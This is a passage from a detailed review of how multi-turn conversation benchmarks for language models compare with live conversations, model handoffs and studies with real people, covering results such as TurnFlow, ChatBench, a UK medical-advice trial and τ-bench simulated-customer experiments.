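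Even when both the original question and the conversation had led to all the supporting passages, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower. The model had received the evidence over several turns but failed to combine it.

A large drop is not inevitable. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average in conversation, although the gap between its good and bad runs nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points but had the highest score in both conditions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on the original questions, but the two were about level in conversation. Anyone choosing between them from single-prompt scores would therefore have seen an advantage for Llama that disappeared in use, at least if the users behaved like the simulated one.

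### Reusing the split-up test

The tests in these experiments are reusable. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* makes the code for the original experiment public, and the researchers also released the split instructions. Li, Li and colleagues, Chen, Wu and Leskovec, and Setti and colleagues all used the benchmark in new studies, while Handa and Azad adapted the procedure to questions that need a search. The original team prepared 100 instructions in about three hours of manual work. Failures in multi-turn conversations can therefore be stored, and storing them doesn't have to take much work.

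The method works well when the correct answer is known in advance and the facts do not depend on what the assistant says. It would suit much of the retreat example. A builder could store the number of guests, the £3,000 limit and the price of each item as separate pieces, and a program could check the total. The tested model would still receive the costs gradually and could make its own mistakes. The pieces would have to come in a fixed order, with the limit before the costs. Handa and Azad similarly fixed the order of their pieces because later clues referred to earlier ones.

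But planning the retreat doesn't require knowing about the tester's delight with the lakeside house, so the rules for splitting instructions would leave it out, even if it had caused the overspending.

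## Experiments comparing stored conversations with live ones

A stored conversation would keep the tester's delight with the lakeside house, because it keeps everything she typed. But in a replay her next messages stay the same whatever the model replies, and a frozen history also determines the assistant's earlier turns. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much this matters by giving models stored and live versions of the same task.

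### A live test with a planned ending

The most direct comparison comes from TurnFlow, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built around a reactive simulated user. Each of its 490 scenarios is a file with three main parts: facts about the user and the situation, what the user wants at each stage and which facts they reveal then, and what the final reply must and must not contain. The simulated user reacts to the tested model, but every conversation is meant to reach the same final question. A language model then extracts evidence from the last reply, and fixed rules convert it to a pass or a fail.

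In one scenario, a beginner wants help with an Excel spreadsheet to track stock. The user gradually adds barcode scanning, a link to the shop's payment system, live updates across several locations, automated dealings with suppliers and demand forecasts, then asks for a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. Each request sounds reasonable, but together they amount to an enterprise software project, so a reply passes only if it rejects the timeline. The tested model recognised the project's complexity but still supplied a plan. The assistant failed the work retreat scenario in much the same way, recognising the limit but still going along with the last request.

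Nine models passed between 43% and 60% of the scenarios. Each passed at least 87% of those that tested whether it could track changing facts. They averaged only about 25% on "scope creep", where the requests outgrow the user's means, and on "goal shift", where the user starts carrying out a plan with unresolved flaws.

Keeping a live conversation on the intended problem takes some engineering. Chen and colleagues compared their simulated user with two simpler ones on 40 scenarios and checked by hand whether each conversation had presented its problem fairly. Theirs did so in 35 scenarios, compared with 14 for a user with instructions fixed in advance for each turn and 3 for a user that received the whole scenario and chose what to reveal. In one conversation, the user with fixed instructions asked for a weekly schedule but never mentioned that they would leave the office fifteen minutes before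 a compulsory call, so no assistant could have spotted the clash.

### Putting the facts in one prompt

Chen and colleagues also took cases that models had consistently failed in conversation and put all the user's facts, limits and the final question into one prompt. The models then consistently passed half of the 320 cases. As a check, they did the same with cases that models had consistently passed. These tests used four models and an earlier version of the scenarios.

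| What the scenario tests | Failures in conversation that passed as one prompt | Passes in conversation that also passed as one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of changing facts | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Combining several limits | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Letting a firm requirement override a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Scope creep | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Goal shift | 1.6% | 13.6% |

For the first two kinds of scenario, a benchmark of restated prompts would miss about four in five of these failures. Chen and colleagues' figures are less clear for scope creep, although they present it as a particularly clear case of a conversation leading a model astray. Only a third of the scope-creep failures disappeared in the single prompt, and 45% of the cases that had passed no longer did so consistently.

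The results for goal shift are stranger still. Restating the conversations as single prompts removed only one of the 64 failures but turned 19 of the 22 passes into failures, so the single prompt was if anything harder than the conversation. This is possibly because a model in conversation can build on its own earlier objections, which a restated prompt doesn't contain. In one published example, Kimi K2.5 told a new graduate that a freelance business plan had serious capacity and pricing problems, then raised them again when the graduate was about to approach the first client.

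### Similar averages and different verdicts

Chen and colleagues then compared the live conversation with stored versions on 200 matched cases. Models passed 32.5% of the cases with a frozen history, 35.0% with replayed user turns and 36.5% live. They passed 43.5% under "fixed disclosure", in which templates, rather than a language model, state the scenario's facts turn by turn. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher score to the templates, which never omit a fact or phrase it obscurely.

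Results from stored and live conversations differ by only eight cases in 200, but an average can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If 40 passes become failures and 40 failures become passes, the pass rate does not move. A builder who saw only the averages could reasonably conclude that stored conversations are a good, inexpensive substitute for live ones, even if many verdicts had changed.

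To look for such changes, the researchers found scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed in live conversation. They then gave the failing model the passing model's stored conversation, either the user's messages alone or the whole exchange up to the last reply. As a control, they gave models their own stored conversations.

| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts that changed in the control |
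|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

User messages borrowed from stored conversations changed about half the verdicts, even though the tested model wrote all its own replies. The messages presumably reflect the replies that prompted them. For example, a user who has just been warned about a plan will write something different from one who has been encouraged.

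These percentages do not apply to conversations in general, because the researchers chose cases on which two models had disagreed. Any changed verdict therefore had to move towards the other model's result. Some of these cases may also have been borderline, so a second live conversation could have produced a different verdict. The control shows that verdicts are stable when a model gets its own conversation back, which is a less demanding test than holding a new one.

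Even so, only the cases on which two models disagree determine which one scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A passes 30 cases that B fails and fails 20 that B passes, so A leads by ten. If B had to continue A's conversations, and its verdicts changed at the rates in the table, B would gain about 19 passes and lose about 12, reducing A's lead to three.

### Every pairing of nine models

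Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models, with one model holding the conversation until the last turn and the other writing the final reply. They used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks and did not select cases for disagreement. In the first benchmark, the model answers ten consecutive questions about a passage. In the second, each of three turns adds instructions about matters such as format, wording and length, and the last reply must satisfy them all.

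Giving a model another model's conversation history made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 72 pairings on the first benchmark and 18 of 72 on the second, where chance would produce three or four. The effects on questions about a passage were small, about 4 points out of 100 in either direction. On the accumulating instructions, they ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano, a small model, finished conversations Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun, probably because it continued the format the stronger model had established.

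Even the small effects could change a ranking. When each model continued from its own earlier answers, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 77.4 on the questions about a passage and GPT-5-mini scored 75.7. When both finished conversations begun by GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek scored 73.0 and GPT-5-mini scored 75.1. These gaps are too small to establish which model is better, but a benchmark built from GPT-5-nano's conversations would have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

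### Coding agents that take over another model's work

An agent's history includes commands, their results and edited files as well as messages. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix bugs in real software, using the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company and had one take over the other's work partway through. The study consisted of 58,000 runs.

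It was meant to advise people who switch models to save money, but the results also show what happens when two models continue the same stored record. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points. The model that wrote the record was continuing its own work.

| Record that both models continued | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Gap when each worked alone |
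|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 60.7% | 69.2% | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 65.6% | 75.8% | 10.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (weaker) | 58.7% | 67.5% | 8.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (stronger) | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 | 22.2 |

In every case, the gap between the stronger and weaker models was less than half as large with stored conversations as with live ones, although the stronger model stayed ahead. The strong model did worse when it continued from a weak start, and the weak model did better when it continued from a strong one. A benchmark built from stored conversations could therefore rank such models correctly but greatly understate the gap between them.

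Removing the record raised Sol's success rate and lowered Luna's. When Sol inherited only Luna's edited files, without the record of how Luna had produced them, it solved 79.7% of the tasks instead of 67.5%. When Luna inherited only Sol's files, it solved 75.4% instead of 81.0%.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) examined how soon a new agent's actions differ from those in a recorded run. The experiment stopped a coding agent 30% or 70% of the way through a run, rebuilt its environment exactly, and continued with either another model or, as a control, the same one. After a switch at the 30% point, about three quarters of the new agents chose a different action from the recorded one at the first step. In the controls, 35% of the smaller model's runs and 6% of the larger model's did so. On average, after an early switch, only the first 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps matched what the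 new agent did. An evaluator who replayed the rest of the recording would be giving the agent the results of commands it had never issued.

Agents can take different steps and reach the same result, and the study offers much weaker evidence about results than about steps. It used two small Qwen models on sets of 30 tasks, and each model on its own solved only 0–3% of the tasks. Switching models changed the outcome in five of about 360 attempts, compared with none of the 359 controls, but those five changes came from only three tasks. If a switch and a control were equally likely to change a task's outcome, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three tasks changing only in the switched attempts. Gonuguntla describes the study as a controlled pilot and leaves more capable agents to later work.

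### Good histories, bad histories and blank ones

Two histories can also differ in quality when their events are the same. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots that play fictional characters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages and the plot, and rewrote the character's side twice, once in specific, natural language and once in flat, repetitive language. Four models each wrote 100 replies to each version, and a language model scored the replies out of five.

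| Model | Score after the good history | Score after the poor history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good history and 0.01 lower after the poor one, but such a small difference, on replies from five conversations, is weak evidence of a reversal. The unequal effect on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is better evidence. The poor history barely lowered GPT-5.1's score but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's considerably, and the gap between them grew from 0.37 to 0.84. Shared histories narrowed the gaps between coding agents, whereas the poor history widened this gap, so benchmark builders cannot correct for the effect by assuming that it always runs in the same direction.

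To check whether the history, rather than the replies, was affecting the grader's scores, Zhu and colleagues showed the grader each reply alongside the other version of the history. Replies written after the good history scored 0.49 higher on average, whichever version the grader saw, so the models had written worse replies after the poor history. Showing the grader the good history lowered a reply's score by 0.16, apparently because a weak reply looks worse after good writing.

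Leaving out the assistant's side of a stored conversation, which benchmark builders might do to avoid favouring any model, can change which tests a model passes. When Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", some failures became passes and some passes became failures. The shorter history was not the reason, because on 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies raised scores by 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 6.9 for the single word.

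Keeping only the most recent replies would not be reliable either. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time, the effect had almost no relation to how close that reply was to the end. They also reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs. To find the reply that caused a failure, a builder therefore needs to repeat the test several times.

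### When stored context is safe to reuse

Some stored histories make little difference. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. These models often cannot start work as agents unprompted, so the researchers gave them the first three steps of another model's run. On 100 software tasks, they compared their usual opening steps, taken from three models, with new ones from a fourth.

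| Tested model | Measure | Usual opening steps | New opening steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Average success per attempt | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Solved at least once in three attempts | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Average success per attempt | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Solved at least once in three attempts | 59.0% | 56.0% |

No score changed by more than 3 points, and the ranking of the two models stayed the same. Having opening steps at all mattered much more. Without them, average success was 24% for Qwen and 28% for MiMo.

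This is the best evidence that the source of a frozen history need not matter much, but it covers a favourable case. In the three opening steps, capable models mostly showed the format and looked through the files, and none had yet tried a repair. The tested model then had up to 30 steps of its own. Qin and colleagues avoided longer openings because some gave away part of the solution. They also compared averages, as Chen and colleagues did when they found a difference of only 4 points between frozen and live conversations. Nobody has counted how many individual tasks changed from pass to fail when the opening steps changed.

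Translation is another case that favours stored conversations. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) covers systems that interpret between two people who do not share a language. Haznitrama and Oh compared fixed transcripts with live conversations between simulated speakers. Only 4 of 12 comparisons differed significantly, all with higher scores in the live version. They conclude that replay captures most of what the live test measures at a fraction of the cost.

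An interpreter can translate most messages well without remembering much of the earlier conversation. In the same study, giving one system the earlier turns improved its score significantly for only three of six language pairs, and by at most 2.4 points. These results therefore provide little evidence about interactive failures.

Developers can build a regression suite from stored conversations with their own model, but they will use it to test the next version, and similar models do not always respond alike to each other's histories. In the TurnFlow controls, giving a model its own stored conversation changed at most 3.6% of verdicts. By contrast, when Khraishi and colleagues paired three GPT-5 models with one another, the borrowed history changed scores by at most 1.3 points on questions about a passage but by up to 10.6 points on tasks with accumulating instructions. A developer can check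 a particular suite by running a sample of its items live with each new version and comparing each verdict with the one from the stored conversation. Comparing only the averages could miss most of the changes.

A stored conversation is the right test when the question is how a model behaves in a situation it did not create. For example, a chatbot provider that switches models mid-conversation needs to know how the new model will continue from the old model's replies.

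Builders can also combine stored and live testing by having the tested model continue a stored conversation with a simulated user. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) compares this method with scoring only the next reply, checking both against 96 comparisons from four live experiments on a chatbot product. Adding three simulated turns raised agreement with the live results from 71.6% to 81.7%, measured by F1, which counts both missed differences and false alarms.

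A few turns may help because the first model's influence fades. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that when a model took over a conversation, it wrote more like its predecessor at first. Most of that resemblance disappeared within one or two turns, though some remained at the twelfth. The experiment measured style, so the effects of mistakes and commitments in the history could last longer. In the product tests, adding more turns did not keep improving the results. When evaluators scored only the final turn, agreement with the live results had fallen to 57.5% by the eighth simulated turn, perhaps because the simulated user had more time to stray from what a real one would say.

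## Studies with real and simulated users

A simulated user costs little and is always available, but only a comparison with real people can show whether it behaves as they do. Studies with people also measure how well a model's score on a fixed item predicts what a person achieves with the model's help, which tests between language models cannot measure.

### Exam questions answered with a chatbot's help

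*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement into conversations. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which developers routinely report scores. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with the help of an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some had to try each question before chatting, while others could go straight to the chatbot. Each correct answer earned ten cents. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, but the main analysis uses only those from the final study of 650 people.

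The researchers also tested both models without people, in two formats. In the letter-only format, which many leaderboards use, the model gets the question and the options and must reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it gets the same text but can reply in any form, and a second model extracts its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its results for people come from the participants who went straight to the chatbot.

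| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74 | 99 | 92 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 49 | 85 | 70 | 41 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44 | 73 | 52 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96 | 97 | 84 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, moral judgement | 80 | 72 | 79 | 73 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43 | 88 | 86 | 81 |
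| Llama, high school maths | 30 | 64 | 62 | 45 |
| Llama, college maths | 30 | 41 | 46 | 40 |
| Llama, physics | 57 | 62 | 67 | 46 |
| Llama, moral judgement | 31 | 49 | 72 | 79 |

Letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. Both formats are static tests with one message and one reply, so about half of the error came from the answer format rather than the absence of a person. The letter-only scores were mostly too low, presumably because a model that must reply with a letter cannot work through a calculation first. The format can also reverse the apparent effect of interaction. On high school maths, working with a person seems to raise GPT-4o's accuracy by 21 points compared with its letter-only score, but to lower it by 15 points compared with its free-text score. Benchmark builders can therefore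 remove much of the distortion with little effort by letting models answer as they would in normal use.

The remaining error of 10 points is an average that hides larger errors on individual questions. People using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% of questions and better on 44%. These errors largely cancelled out, which is why Llama's free-text scores look accurate in four of the five subjects. Across questions, the correlation between free-text accuracy and accuracy with a person was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if working with a person had made no difference.

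Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the person asking the question in nearly its original words, the model answering and the person submitting that answer. To find out what went wrong in the others, the researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its free-text attempts. GPT-4o had given the right answer in just 36% of these conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in the rest. People had often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a fact that a maths problem needed.

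People also made up for some of the models' mistakes. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but that a person using it got right. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had produced the right answer, so the person's messages had probably helped it. In others, the person noticed the model's mistake. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points on the free-text benchmark, but by only 9 among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first. The benchmark therefore ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated the difference between them. Llama made more mistakes for people to notice, which helps explain why the gap shrank.

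The interface stopped people from copying and pasting the question, so they had to reword it. Chang and colleagues defend this by arguing that someone with a question of their own has nothing to paste. That is reasonable for many uses, but a student with a homework sheet can paste each question word for word, and the free-text score may be a good prediction for that student.

### Medical advice for the public

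*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors compiled the list of acceptable conditions. Three groups each used one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

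When the models received a whole scenario in one message, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

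The models named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, so the average fell by about 26 points before participants gave their answers. It fell by at least another 34 points because participants left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned.

The first loss arose partly because people gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the opening message was incomplete, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models also made mistakes of their own. In two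 transcripts, the model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail.

As for the second loss, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The scoring rule probably makes this loss look larger than it was. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours longer lists, and some participants may have written down less than they understood.

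A benchmark that used these scenarios as restated prompts would have missed both losses. Bean, Payne and colleagues checked whether two other kinds of test would have predicted them. One was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

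The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, so on average the simulation reproduced more than half of the drop from the models' own score to the human one. But it did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated and human scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they rule out a close match. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario pairs, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

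### Studies since the medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have released much stronger models since. A newer model might well prompt users to say whether a headache came on suddenly, which would reduce the first loss. It is harder to predict whether people would make better use of the model's answer.

Trained users can benefit a great deal from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those who used a model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This result is compatible with the failure among the general public, because medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis.

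The chatbot's design also matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that followed a structured plan to prepare people for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured agents as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's circumstances, and about equally safe. People who used the structured agents were also more likely to feel prepared. However, the study did not measure whether anyone reached a correct diagnosis.

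*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also supports the point about answer formats, in decisions about how urgently a patient needs care, but it had no human participants. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that evidence on symptom assessment and self-care came mainly from people's own accounts of their views and use. None of this work compares a model alone with members of the public using it, so it cannot show whether the gap in the medical trial has closed.

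*MedRoundsQA* (2026) cites that gap as a reason to build benchmarks with simulated patients, which evaluators could run before paying for studies with people. In its test of 60 difficult cases, doctors in training and language models could question the same simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The doctors diagnosed 48% correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bean, Payne and colleagues instead recommended testing with real people, based on their own results. The two positions can be reconciled, because a simulated patient can show whether a model asks good questions but not whether a worried person will understand and act on the answer.

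### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a reusable test of how models handle conversations with customers, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer and the tested model plays the customer service agent.

The model playing the customer receives a private instruction. In one task, a customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on her card. She asks whether the agent can split the payment between two cards. If that is impossible, she asks about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to cheaper versions, and as a last resort she cancels the order. Replayed user turns could not follow these branches. The agent never sees her instruction. It has the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders,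 and it has to find out the rest by asking her.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. This grading is quick and works however the conversation goes, but the agent fails if it solves the problem in a way the task's author did not foresee.

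Researchers have since extended the design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer in τ²-bench can also use tools, as someone would when following instructions from technical support. *MUA-RL* itself uses simulated users to train agents as well as test them. *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers more kinds of service, emphasises that the test runs without human participants and that its fixed data and tools make it reproducible. The customer's messages can still vary, though.

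### Changing only the simulated customer

An agent's benchmark score can depend on which model plays the simulated customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with two other models in between. A developer who upgraded the simulated customer between two releases could mistake the nine-point difference for progress by the agent.

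In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a larger effect with newer models. They ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, and its average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of seven models played the customer. They ran each task only once per customer, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point range over that many tasks.

They also checked whether the simulated customers obeyed their own instructions. The customer had broken at least one in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened a call about a phone problem by giving a name and number, although the task was partly meant to test whether the agent would ask for them. Such disclosures lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and in many comparisons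 the rate rose. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information, so it got the same score for an easier task.

Evaluators therefore cannot identify faulty simulators from the agent's scores. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.7% of the telephone support tasks whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of its conversations, compared with 73.7% for the older and much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini.

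These figures come from a language model that wrote and applied the criteria, and it missed some faults. In 54 of the telephone support conversations, the customer failed to take a required action, but the model found nothing wrong in 23 of them. Jain and Sandhu also say that they measured how closely simulated users followed a script, not how closely they resembled people. One simulated customer broke the rules of the test by claiming to have switched off a phone's airplane mode without doing so, but real customers sometimes do the same.

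### Simulated customers compared with people

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 shop tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. The agent's success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, but it was 45.2% with American participants.

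That small difference in the averages hid larger ones at particular difficulty levels. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks that it had passed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans. The first gap is partly an artefact, because the same five runs determined both a task's difficulty and its simulated score. An agent that failed a task five times would probably pass it occasionally in more runs. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but each level contained only three tasks.

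The differences between groups of people are more troubling, because every group was compared with the same simulated scores. In the table, calibration error is the gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with people, averaged across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
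| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited only white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so dialect may not be the only cause. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance. A test with a single simulated customer produces a single score, which cannot show whether a product works worse for some users.

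People and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | With simulated customers | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer working only from the simulated failures would spend most of their time correcting the agent's actions and might overlook the misunderstandings that cause failures with real customers. The simulated customer was at fault in two in five simulated failures, but the benchmark counts these against the agent.

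The largest comparison of simulated and real users is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

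Differences between how people and GPT-4o wrote in the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used polite expressions in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add three bags to a different booking.

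Real customers may be even harder to deal with than the participants in this study. The participants were paid to act out someone else's problem, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a language model accepted as conscientious role play. In a check of this filter, it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher judged acceptable.

They also asked people whether the agent had succeeded, and the answers often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grader. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it passed. Some of these disagreements may not be grader errors, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid. But a pass on τ-bench is a poor guide to whether the customer was satisfied.

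### Making simulators more like people

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person has so far improved some things and made others worse. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use fewer polite expressions, its results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

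Among the 31 models that Zhou and colleagues tested as simulated users, general ability correlated with human-like behaviour only within the GPT family. Four small models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users did worse than most general-purpose models, apparently because they had trouble following complicated instructions.

Training on conversations from the same kind of task has worked better. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on their participants' conversations about 237 of the exam questions, then had it play the user on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between each method's per-question accuracy and that of real people using the same chatbot.

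| Method of predicting people's accuracy | GPT-4o as chatbot | Llama as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's accuracy less well than a single free-text question did. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it overestimated how well they would do. A simulated conversation can therefore be worse than a well-designed static item, even though it looks more realistic. After training, the simulated user was the best of these methods, though for Llama it was only slightly better than the free-text question. The training and test conversations came from the same study, so the result does not show that the simulated user would work for shopping or medical advice. A builder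 might have to collect new human conversations for each kind of task.

Zhou and colleagues, who documented the faults of untrained simulators, still consider them valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. A simulated customer that is too helpful may not distort these comparisons if it helps every agent equally. The τ-bench studies cannot show whether it does, or whether people and simulators would rank agents in the same order, because each study paired its human participants with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then checking the ranking by having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

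Simulated users seem even better suited to regression suites, since the suite's owners can keep the same simulated user from one version of a product to the next. But an over-helpful simulated user can hide a fault. If a new version of an assistant stops asking customers for details it needs, the suite will still pass when the simulated customer volunteers those details anyway.

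## Statistics on how benchmarks age

A test can keep passing while real users run into trouble because its simulated user is too helpful, or because the test is old. Once a benchmark is public, developers can see which items their models fail and train on similar ones, and copies of the items can end up in training data. Models also get better over time. All of these raise scores, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

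### How many benchmarks no longer separate models

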